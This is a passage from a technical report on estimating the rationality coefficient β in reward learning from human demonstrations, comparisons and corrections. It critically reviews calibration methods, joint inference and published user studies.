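### When the two types don't overlap

If the demonstrations concern only the rug and the comparisons only dirt, the learner has no shared weight from which to calculate the ratio. Even a shared feature may not be enough. Suppose that in every demonstrated choice, the option with one more unit of time on the rug also leaves one more unit of dirt. The learner can then estimate only the sum of the two weights from the demonstrations, say 0.6. If the comparisons concern only the rug and give it a weight of 2, the learner still can't calculate the ratio, because it can't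 determine how much of the 0.6 belongs to the rug. If the comparisons also cover dirt and give a sum of 3, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 3, which is again 0.2.

Some methods deliberately reduce the overlap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons to fill in what demonstrations left out. The robot works out which features the demonstrator neglected, discards what the demonstrations implied about them, and asks the person to compare options that differ in them. It can also tell the person to focus on those features, in which case it sets β to zero for every other feature in its model.

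With that instruction, the weights of the neglected features come only from comparisons and the other weights only from demonstrations. The designer chooses β for the comparisons. If it is twice the true value, the neglected features get about half the weight they should have relative to the rest, and the designer cannot detect the error from any answer. This is a drawback of not asking people about features they have already demonstrated well.

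A few questions that trade one group of features against the other would help. If the owner is equally likely to accept one unit of time on the rug or two units of dirt, time on the rug has twice the weight of dirt, whatever β is. The designer needs several questions to find this point of indifference. The owner would also have to weigh all the features in these questions, so the designer would have to drop the instruction to focus on a few.

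### When the two estimates disagree in direction

Suppose the demonstrations give weights of (0.4, 0.05) and the comparisons again give (2, 1). The ratio of the demonstration weight to the comparison weight is 0.2 for the rug and 0.05 for dirt, so no pair of coefficients fits both feedback types. If the gap is too large for sampling error, something in the shared model is wrong. The owner may have forgotten about dirt while steering, planned only a few steps ahead, or cared about something the features don't include.

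The comparisons can help to tell whether the owner overlooked the dirt or doesn't care about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses guided demonstrations to make this distinction. Here the comparisons show that the owner does care about dirt, so inattention is the more likely explanation.

If the two types share only one feature, its weights determine the ratio, but there is no other shared feature to check it against. Each additional shared feature provides one check. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because a bias that affects both types equally leaves the directions the same. For example, an owner who undervalues later rewards when steering may also undervalue them when judging recordings.

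### Calibration on known rewards

A calibration task removes the unknown reward, so the designer can look for the β that makes the person's feedback most probable. With cᵢ for the person's i-th choice, the estimate used by Ghosal and colleagues is the β that maximises

Under a Boltzmann model with rationality coefficient β and reward r, the log-likelihood of the observed choices cᵢ is Σᵢ [ β · r(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β · r(c′)) ], where the inner sum runs over the options c′ available in choice i.

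Suppose the owner is told that going round the rug is worth 2, crossing it is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0. In twenty attempts, they go round 13 times, cross five times and stay put twice, which earns 1.55 on average. A Boltzmann chooser earns the same average when β is 0.94, so the estimate of β is 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.34.

Estimating β from demonstrations is still a search over a single number, but it takes more computation because the learner has to recalculate the soft Q-values for each β it tries.

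Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from twenty simulated answers of each feedback type, five per reward. They report a mean error of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops, and conclude that the procedure is highly accurate.

The average error of 0.06 for comparisons is surprisingly low. One comparison with a return gap g provides information of g² · p(1 − p) about β, where p is the probability of choosing the better answer. This is at most 0.44/β², reached when p is about 92%, so an unbiased estimate from twenty comparisons has a standard error of at least 34% of β. An average error of 0.06 would therefore be plausible for a β of about 0.2, but not for a β of 1. Ghosal and colleagues don't say which true values the averages cover, or whether errors in opposite directions cancel. A standard error of 5% of β would require at least 900 comparisons.

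Easy questions make the estimate worse. If β is 1 and every gap is 5, the owner answers all twenty questions correctly 87% of the time. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as β increases, so the estimate is whatever maximum the designer has set. Calibration works best with questions that the person sometimes gets wrong.

### What a calibration task may fail to measure

The calibration task may be easier or harder than the real one. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, participants saw a numerical reward for each colour and, for each comparison, how many steps the robot had spent on each colour. They had unlimited time and could answer by multiplying and adding. People who judge by their own taste have no such numbers, so they may be less consistent, or more consistent if the judgement is easier than the arithmetic.

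The study can't show which, because participants worked towards an assigned reward throughout. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four rewards and tested it on a fifth, which participants had also been shown as numbers. This tests whether β carries over from one assigned reward to another. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to get people to adopt a given reward and give feedback based on it, but note that calibration has worked in a driving simulator.

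β can also differ between rewards, as it did for their simulated optimists. A designer can look for this by fitting β to each calibration reward separately. But five comparisons give a standard error of at least 68% of β, so only very large differences would show.

The estimated coefficient also depends on the units of reward. A β of 0.94 per point is hard to apply to an owner's own wishes, because nobody knows how many points a clean rug is worth to them. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by scaling every reward to length 1. If the same person does the calibration task with both demonstrations and comparisons, the ratio of the two estimates doesn't depend on the unit. The ratio also stays the same if people take more or less care over an assigned reward than over their own, as long as this changes both coefficients by the same factor.

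### Inferring β and the reward together

Designers can skip calibration by inferring β together with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) do this for demonstrations in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. They model the demonstrator as choosing actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on optimal Q-values, and they place a prior on both the reward and β.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's algorithm draws a reward and a β from the priors, solves for the policy the pair implies, and calculates the probability of the observed actions under that policy. If this probability is higher than the current pair's, the new pair replaces the current one. If it is lower, the new pair replaces the current one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new pair's probability to the current pair's. After thousands of repetitions, the pairs the algorithm has visited approximate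 the joint posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew 10,000 samples.

The priors have to separate β from the size of the reward. In these experiments, the prior for each reward was uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior for β was a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. Suppose unlimited comparisons of two outcomes show that the owner picks the better one 73% of the time. Then β times the gap between their rewards is 1. The gap can't exceed 1, so β must be at least 1, but the comparisons can't narrow it down further. With the gamma prior, the posterior mean of β is 2.1. If that prior had the same shape but a mean of 10, the posterior mean would be 6.6.

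The printed algorithm also mistakenly divides the probability of the actions by the prior densities, although the formulas in the text imply no such division. If the code did the same, the division would cancel the gamma prior and make all values of β equally likely in advance, which favours high values.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis judged the method by the policies it produced. They don't report how close the inferred β was to the true β, and the best policy for a reward doesn't depend on the reward's scale. Their experiments therefore support the method for learning rewards, but don't show that it estimates β accurately.

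With several feedback types, the same approach can give each type its own β while all of them share one reward. If the types overlap, the data determine the ratios between the βs, and the priors matter mainly for their overall scale.

If the candidate rewards have a fixed size, a learner can estimate β from one type of feedback by averaging the likelihood over the candidates, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest for practical use. Suppose the learner considers only two rewards, one in which going round the rug is better by 1 and one in which crossing it is better by 1. A single answer gives no information about β, because either answer has an average probability of one half at every β. Two answers to the same question are more likely to agree if β is high. The learner therefore estimates β from how consistent the person is, whereas calibration measures how much of a known reward they earn.

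This makes a large difference for systematic errors. For the owner who always crosses the rug out of habit, calibration gives a β of 0, while joint inference gives a very high β and a reward that favors crossing.

Bobu and colleagues tested joint inference on demonstrations from people who guided a robot arm by hand. The robot considered a grid of values for β and for weight vectors of length 1, all equally likely at first, and updated the probability of every combination after each demonstration. It couldn't sum over all possible trajectories, so it used 1,500 that were each optimal for some randomly chosen reward. Bobu and colleagues concede that this choice has no theoretical justification. The choice of trajectories affects the estimate, because the same demonstration can imply a different β when it is compared with different trajectories.

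Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a cup while avoiding a laptop. In ten cases, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β. The peak was at 100 for the best demonstration but at about 1 for all twelve together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A single β for a group can therefore understate how careful most of its members are.

The same people had trouble with a feature that the robot's model did include. This feature measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point of the path, so the ideal path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot interpreted a single such demonstration as noisy, even though the person had moved the arm as intended. After all twelve demonstrations, it identified the right feature.

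### Estimating β from the effort of a correction

A push on a robot's arm contains information that a comparison lacks, because the person could have achieved the same result with a better or worse push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this information to estimate β without knowing the reward.

The robot first calculates how the push u changes its trajectory and what features the new trajectory has. Next, it finds the push u* that would have produced the same feature values with the least effort. All pushes that produce those features have the same task reward, so the reward cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only effort remains. In the later version by Bobu and colleagues, the estimate is

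β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort.

Suppose the person can push down or sideways, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is the height of the cup. A push of 3 down and 1 sideways has a squared effort of 10. Pushing straight down would have the same effect on the cup's height with a squared effort of 9, so β is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. A push of 1 down and 3 sideways also has a squared effort of 10, but the smallest push with the same effect has a squared effort of 1, so β falls to 2 / (2 × 9) ≈ 0.11.

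The formula's numerator is slightly too large because requiring the same height fixes one direction of the push, leaving only k − 1 directions in which noise can appear. For an arm with seven joints and one feature, the formula overestimates β by about a sixth. The scatter in the estimates is a bigger problem. If the Boltzmann model is correct and height changes in proportion to the push, an estimate from a single push falls between 0.56 and 4.3 times the true β 90% of the time.

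The cost of effort, λ, sets the scale of β here, so the designer has to know it. If the true λ is twice the assumed one, the formula doubles β. The 2018 version leaves λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1. To put this β on the same scale as the β of comparisons, the designer needs λ in the same units as the rest of the reward.

The estimate also assumes that the person first chooses the right features and then pushes imperfectly, and it measures only the second step. Someone who pushes the cup straight down and later realises that it should have been higher gets a high β because the push was efficient, even though the correction was a mistake.

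### Noisy people and missing features

Bobu and colleagues wanted the estimate mainly as a warning that a correction may be about something the robot has no feature for. Suppose the owner pushes the arm away from their body, the robot has no feature for that distance, and the push also lowers the cup. An ordinary learner concludes that the owner wants the cup lower. But the push is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the estimated β is low, which suggests that the owner wanted something else.

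To test this, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of its cup. They then calculated β as if the robot's model included only some of these features. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct, although it varied widely in those cases. It was mostly close to zero when the model left that feature out.

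The researchers fitted one distribution to the β estimates from corrections of features the robot knew, and another to the estimates from corrections of features it didn't know. The robot uses these distributions to calculate the probability that a new correction concerns a feature it knows, and it learns less from the correction if that probability is low. It doesn't put the estimated β into the choice model. The error in the numerator does no harm here, because it affects the labelled corrections and the new ones alike. The method needs its own calibration phase, with corrections for which the designer knows what the person intended.

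With demonstrations, the robot can stop and ask for help if the most likely β is below some threshold for every candidate reward. This check could miss a problem when features are correlated. In another test, people kept the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with a high β that they wanted to protect the laptop.

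False alarms are possible too, because clumsiness also lowers β. Suppose one owner's pushes drift sideways by 3, −3, 3 and −3, and another's by 3 every time. The formula squares each drift, so it gives both owners the same β. But the first owner's errors average out, while the second owner is probably steering the arm away from something. A robot that also recorded the direction of each drift could distinguish the two owners after a few corrections.

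## Whether estimating the coefficient improves the learned reward

In simulations with one feedback type, fitting β lowered regret mainly when people were much noisier than the default value implied. Fitting β can help more when the learner can choose between feedback types, because a wrong β can also lead it to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people, and their paper is still the main direct evidence on fitting a coefficient for each feedback type.

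### Choosing the question and interpreting the answer

An active learner decides what to ask next. It might request a demonstration from a particular starting point, show the person two trajectories to compare, or show one trajectory and ask where it should stop. The learner in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments picks the question x with the highest expected information gain,

gain(x) = E[ log P(c | x, r) − log P(c | x) ],

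where c is the person's answer, P(c | x, r) is its Boltzmann probability under the reward r, and P(c | x) is the average of that probability over the learner's current belief. The expectation runs over the rewards the learner considers possible and the answers each would produce. With logarithms to base 2, the gain is in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely rewards.

The learner uses β to predict how informative the answer to each question will be, and then to determine how much to update on the answer it gets. If it chooses questions badly but interprets the answers with the true β, it wastes questions but doesn't distort the learned reward, because Bayes' rule gives the right posterior as long as the learner chose each question using only earlier answers. Interpreting the answers with a wrong β can distort the learned reward.

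A wrong β can leave the learner's choice of questions unchanged, for the same reason that it can merely rescale the learned reward. If every feedback type has the same β and the learner has no prior expectation about the reward's size, its belief about the product β · r is the same whatever β it assumes, so it asks the same questions. But if the learner assumes the wrong ratio between two feedback types' coefficients, rescaling the reward can't correct its choice between those types.

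### Why comparisons can tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues first gave their simulated people the same β for every feedback type. In their grid world, demonstrations were the most informative type only at high β, even though a person giving a demonstration chooses from all possible trajectories. At low β, the best comparison had a higher expected gain than the best demonstration.

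They explain this crossover with a toy model, shown here with illustrative numbers. An owner wants a room to be warmer, cooler, brighter or dimmer, so there are four possible rewards, all equally likely. For each wish there is one bold option, such as turning the heating right up, and nine mild ones, which makes 40 options in all. A bold option is worth 2 if it moves the room in the direction the owner wants and −2 if it moves it in the opposite direction. For mild options, these values are 1 and −1. Any option that affects whichever of temperature or brightness the owner doesn't care about is worth 0.5.

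In a demonstration, the owner picks from all 40 options. In a comparison, the robot picks two and the owner chooses between them.

| β | Demonstrations that use a mild option | Information from a demonstration | Information from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.10 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 1 | 84% | 0.31 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 2 | 66% | 0.84 bits | 0.83 bits |
| 3 | 39% | 1.42 bits | 0.95 bits |

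Bold choices reveal more about the owner's wishes than mild ones do, but at low β the owner mostly picks mild options because there are so many of them. In a comparison between two bold options, the owner can't pick a mild one. At a β of 3, the owner demonstrates the bold option they want 60% of the time, and a single such demonstration almost identifies the reward. A comparison provides at most one bit, and identifying one reward out of four takes two bits.

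A comparison may also be about something the owner doesn't care about. An owner who cares only about brightness will choose at random between more and less heating. Ghosal and colleagues point out that this drawback grows with the number of things the owner might care about. If there is only one, comparisons are more informative at every β.

Their own calculation includes only comparisons between opposite bold options, such as turning the heating right up or right down. When β is about 1 or higher, the robot in this example learns more from comparing a bold heating option with a bold lighting option. The table uses whichever comparison teaches the robot more, and the crossover still occurs, but at a higher β of about 2.

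Comparisons have this advantage only if the robot selects them well. As β approaches zero in the example, a comparison of two randomly chosen options carries only about half as much information as a demonstration. Larian and colleagues sampled feedback at random in a grid world with lava and found that emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons, because two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

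Which type of feedback is most informative also depends on how much of it there is. Larian and colleagues studied a teacher who makes no mistakes, which corresponds to an infinite β. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, in line with the high-β end of the crossover. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because they can rank any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting point.

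These results count against a fixed rule such as starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons. If the demonstrator is very noisy, the demonstrations may use up questions while providing little information.

The crossover is also based on information per question and does not account for effort, a limitation that Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. Merker and colleagues compared workload questionnaires from 12 people who answered comparisons and 12 others who guided a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload scores were 17.4 and 24.2, respectively, but that difference was not statistically significant.

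In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the learner chooses a feedback format by weighing how much information each format has provided so far, how likely the person is to reply in it, and how much effort a reply takes. It also deliberately tries formats it has rarely used. This lets it learn from experience which formats are worth requesting. However, an informative answer and a mistaken one can both change its belief a lot, so the learner needs some model of noise to tell them apart.

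### Correcting one use of β at a time

To separate the two uses of β, Ghosal and colleagues ran four versions of the active learner. One used the true coefficients both to choose which feedback to request and to interpret it, one used the default for both, and the other two each used the true coefficients for one step and the default for the other. They tested all four versions with three combinations of true and assumed values.

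| Assumed β for every type | True β | Where the true β mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, stops 1 | Mainly in choosing questions |
| 10 | Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | Mainly in interpreting answers |
| Higher than every true value | Highest for comparisons | In choosing, but also in interpreting |

In the first case, comparisons are by far the most reliable feedback, and a learner given the true coefficients selects comparisons. Interpreting the answers with the default coefficient of 1 then does little harm, because it underestimates the true value of 10. A learner that uses the default to choose the type of feedback can't account for demonstrations being almost random.

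In the second case, demonstrations are the most reliable feedback, and the learner mostly asks for them even with the default coefficient. That choice is reasonable, but the learner treats the demonstrators as ten times as rational as they are and gives their mistakes too much weight. In the third case, the default leads the learner away from comparisons and also makes it overestimate their reliability, so the coefficient matters both for choosing feedback and for interpreting it.

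These experiments measure the value of knowing β exactly, because the simulated people follow the Boltzmann model and the corrected versions receive the true coefficients instead of estimates. The candidate rewards also all have a length of 1, which matters most in the second case. The default learner there relied mainly on demonstrations, so its β was wrong by the same factor of ten for most of its data. A learner that could shrink the reward should be able to compensate for much of that error. Rescaling wouldn't help in the first case, where the default learner asks for the wrong feedback, so the benefit of knowing β when choosing questions seems to depend less on the fixed length.

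Choosing a question also requires a less precise estimate of β than interpreting the answer, because the learner only needs to know which question is more informative. In the heating and lighting example, if β is 1 for comparisons, the best comparison is more informative than a demonstration whenever β for demonstrations is below about 1.3. A designer who is confident that people demonstrate less reliably than they compare could therefore make the right choice without calibrating either coefficient.

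### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues studied seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four and used that β to infer the remaining one, for a total of 35 trials. They compared the fitted learner with one that assumed β = 1, using a two-tailed paired t-test.

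| Feedback used | p-value for fitted against default |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.02 |
| Comparisons only | 0.34 |
| Active choice between the two | 0.0001 |

Fitting the rationality coefficient β improved the reward learned from demonstrations, and it helped most when the learner could choose between feedback types. It made no clear difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost optimally. One would expect this pattern from the simulations.

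However, the researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered a circle that moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if they didn't press a key in time. A run lasted at most 25 steps, or about four seconds. Comparisons had no time limit. The study therefore shows that fitting can help when one feedback type is much noisier than another, but not how often ordinary interfaces produce such a gap. Participants also gave all their demonstrations before their comparisons, so they had more practice with the task when they compared trajectories.

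The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats the 35 trials as independent although they come from only seven people. A clumsy person is likely to be clumsy for all five rewards. The data used to fit the coefficients also overlap, since any two trials from the same person share three of their four calibration rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues don't report how strongly each person's results were correlated with one another. If the correlation were 0.5, a test that allowed for it would give a p-value of about 0.2 for demonstrations and 0.04 for active learning. If it were 0.2, the p-values would be about 0.12 and 0.02. In both cases, only the active learning result would remain significant at the 0.05 level.

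The study also tests only whether β carries over from one assigned reward to another, and the conditions made that easy. Participants gave all the feedback in the same grid world with the same controls, and they saw their running score during each demonstration.

Participants gave their feedback in fixed blocks, and the researchers tested the learners on it afterwards. The active learner therefore seems to have chosen from recorded answers, and only ten were available for each reward. How accurate β is might matter more for a learner that could design its own questions.

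The study compares the fitted coefficients only with a default of 1. It doesn't test what happens when a designer sees that the controls are slippery and sets a low β for demonstrations, as DemPref's designers did. That might have achieved some or all of the improvement without calibration.

Calibration requires extra feedback. For each reward, the fitted learner could use 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons about other rewards to interpret at most ten answers about the one it had to learn. Someone teaching a robot a single task could give those 40 answers about that task instead, and Ghosal and colleagues don't compare the two options. Calibration makes more sense if the same person will teach many rewards with the same interface.

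### Combining six types without fitting β

Larger experiments have used several feedback types, but they haven't tested fitted coefficients. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking and driving tasks. The types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description gives a score to a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference compares two such groups.

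The main experiments used feedback without added noise. In further experiments, a single setting controlled the noise in all six feedback types. The paper calls this setting β, but a higher value means more noise, the opposite of β's meaning in this report. The simulation added random errors to the true rewards and derived the ratings and descriptions from the altered values. It reversed a comparison when the errors changed which option scored higher, so pairs with similar rewards were the most likely to be reversed. For demonstrations, it added errors to the recorded states and actions.

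At the same noise setting, rewards learned from descriptions were fairly robust, while those learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. This suggests that the same setting doesn't make all feedback types equally unreliable. The researchers recommend studies with people to find realistic settings for each type.

They combined the types by training a separate reward model on each one and averaging the six predictions. A second version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty, measured by the disagreement between parts of each model. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combined models did as well as the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, they did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse.

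Leaving out a bad feedback type helped more consistently. In early trials on HalfCheetah, corrections gave the worst results of the types tested. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone. Combinations of three types also did much better without corrections, and a combination of four that included them did relatively poorly. A learner could get a similar benefit by giving an unreliable type a very low β, but the experiments didn't test this.

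Averaging separate models also avoids one problem with a shared likelihood: in the earlier pooling example, fitting one reward to both feedback types reversed the order of the weights. Averaging the two separate estimates, (0.4, 0.2) and (2, 1), gives (1.2, 0.6), which keeps the weights in the right order. With plenty of data, each model is a rescaled version of the true reward, and so is their average.

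Averaging works only if each feedback type can identify the whole reward on its own. If demonstrations reveal only the weight on the rug, 0.4, and comparisons reveal only the weight on dirt, 1, the average is (0.2, 0.5) and the order is wrong again. With little data, averaging also gives a poorly measured weight from one feedback type as much influence as a well-measured one from another. In early trials, the researchers put each model's predictions on a common scale before averaging them. This stops the model with the largest rewards from dominating but solves neither problem.

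The experiments also show that a more accurate reward doesn't always produce a better agent. In the Humanoid walking task, some agents performed nearly at expert level even though their learned rewards correlated only weakly with the true one. Moderate noise sometimes improved an agent's performance, especially with corrections, even though it made the reward model less accurate. A test of fitted coefficients would therefore need to measure the agent's regret as well as the error in the learned reward.

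### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test that fits a separate β to each feedback type and uses feedback from people or language models. *MAVRL* doesn't meet both criteria because its feedback is simulated.

Work on language models has mostly varied β within pairwise preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* suggests that its method could extend to demonstrations, but tests only comparisons. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses language models to rate how much two responses differ in meaning, then gives each pair a temperature between 0.03 and 0.3, with higher values for larger differences. The temperature multiplies the learned difference between the responses inside the logistic formula, so changing it from pair to pair resembles changing the rationality coefficient.

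*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to fitting β by estimating the reward together with a rationality scale that varies between answers. The formula for this scale fixes a coefficient to set the overall level, which preferences alone can't determine. The approach could in principle give each feedback type its own level, but the paper applies it only to pairwise preferences.

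In the closest recent test with people, by Merker and colleagues, twelve participants answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot discarded what the demonstrations had implied about a neglected feature, and whether it both told the person to focus on that feature and set β to zero for the others. Each change improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

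The study doesn't show how much the coefficients contributed, because it always paired the instruction to the person with the change in β. The method also sets the coefficients by assumption instead of estimating them. Setting β to zero is right only if people completely ignore the other features, and one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, even though the simulated person followed the instruction and ignored the other features. The answers carried no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. The method also limited the length of the weight vector to 1, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the weights on the others had to shrink.
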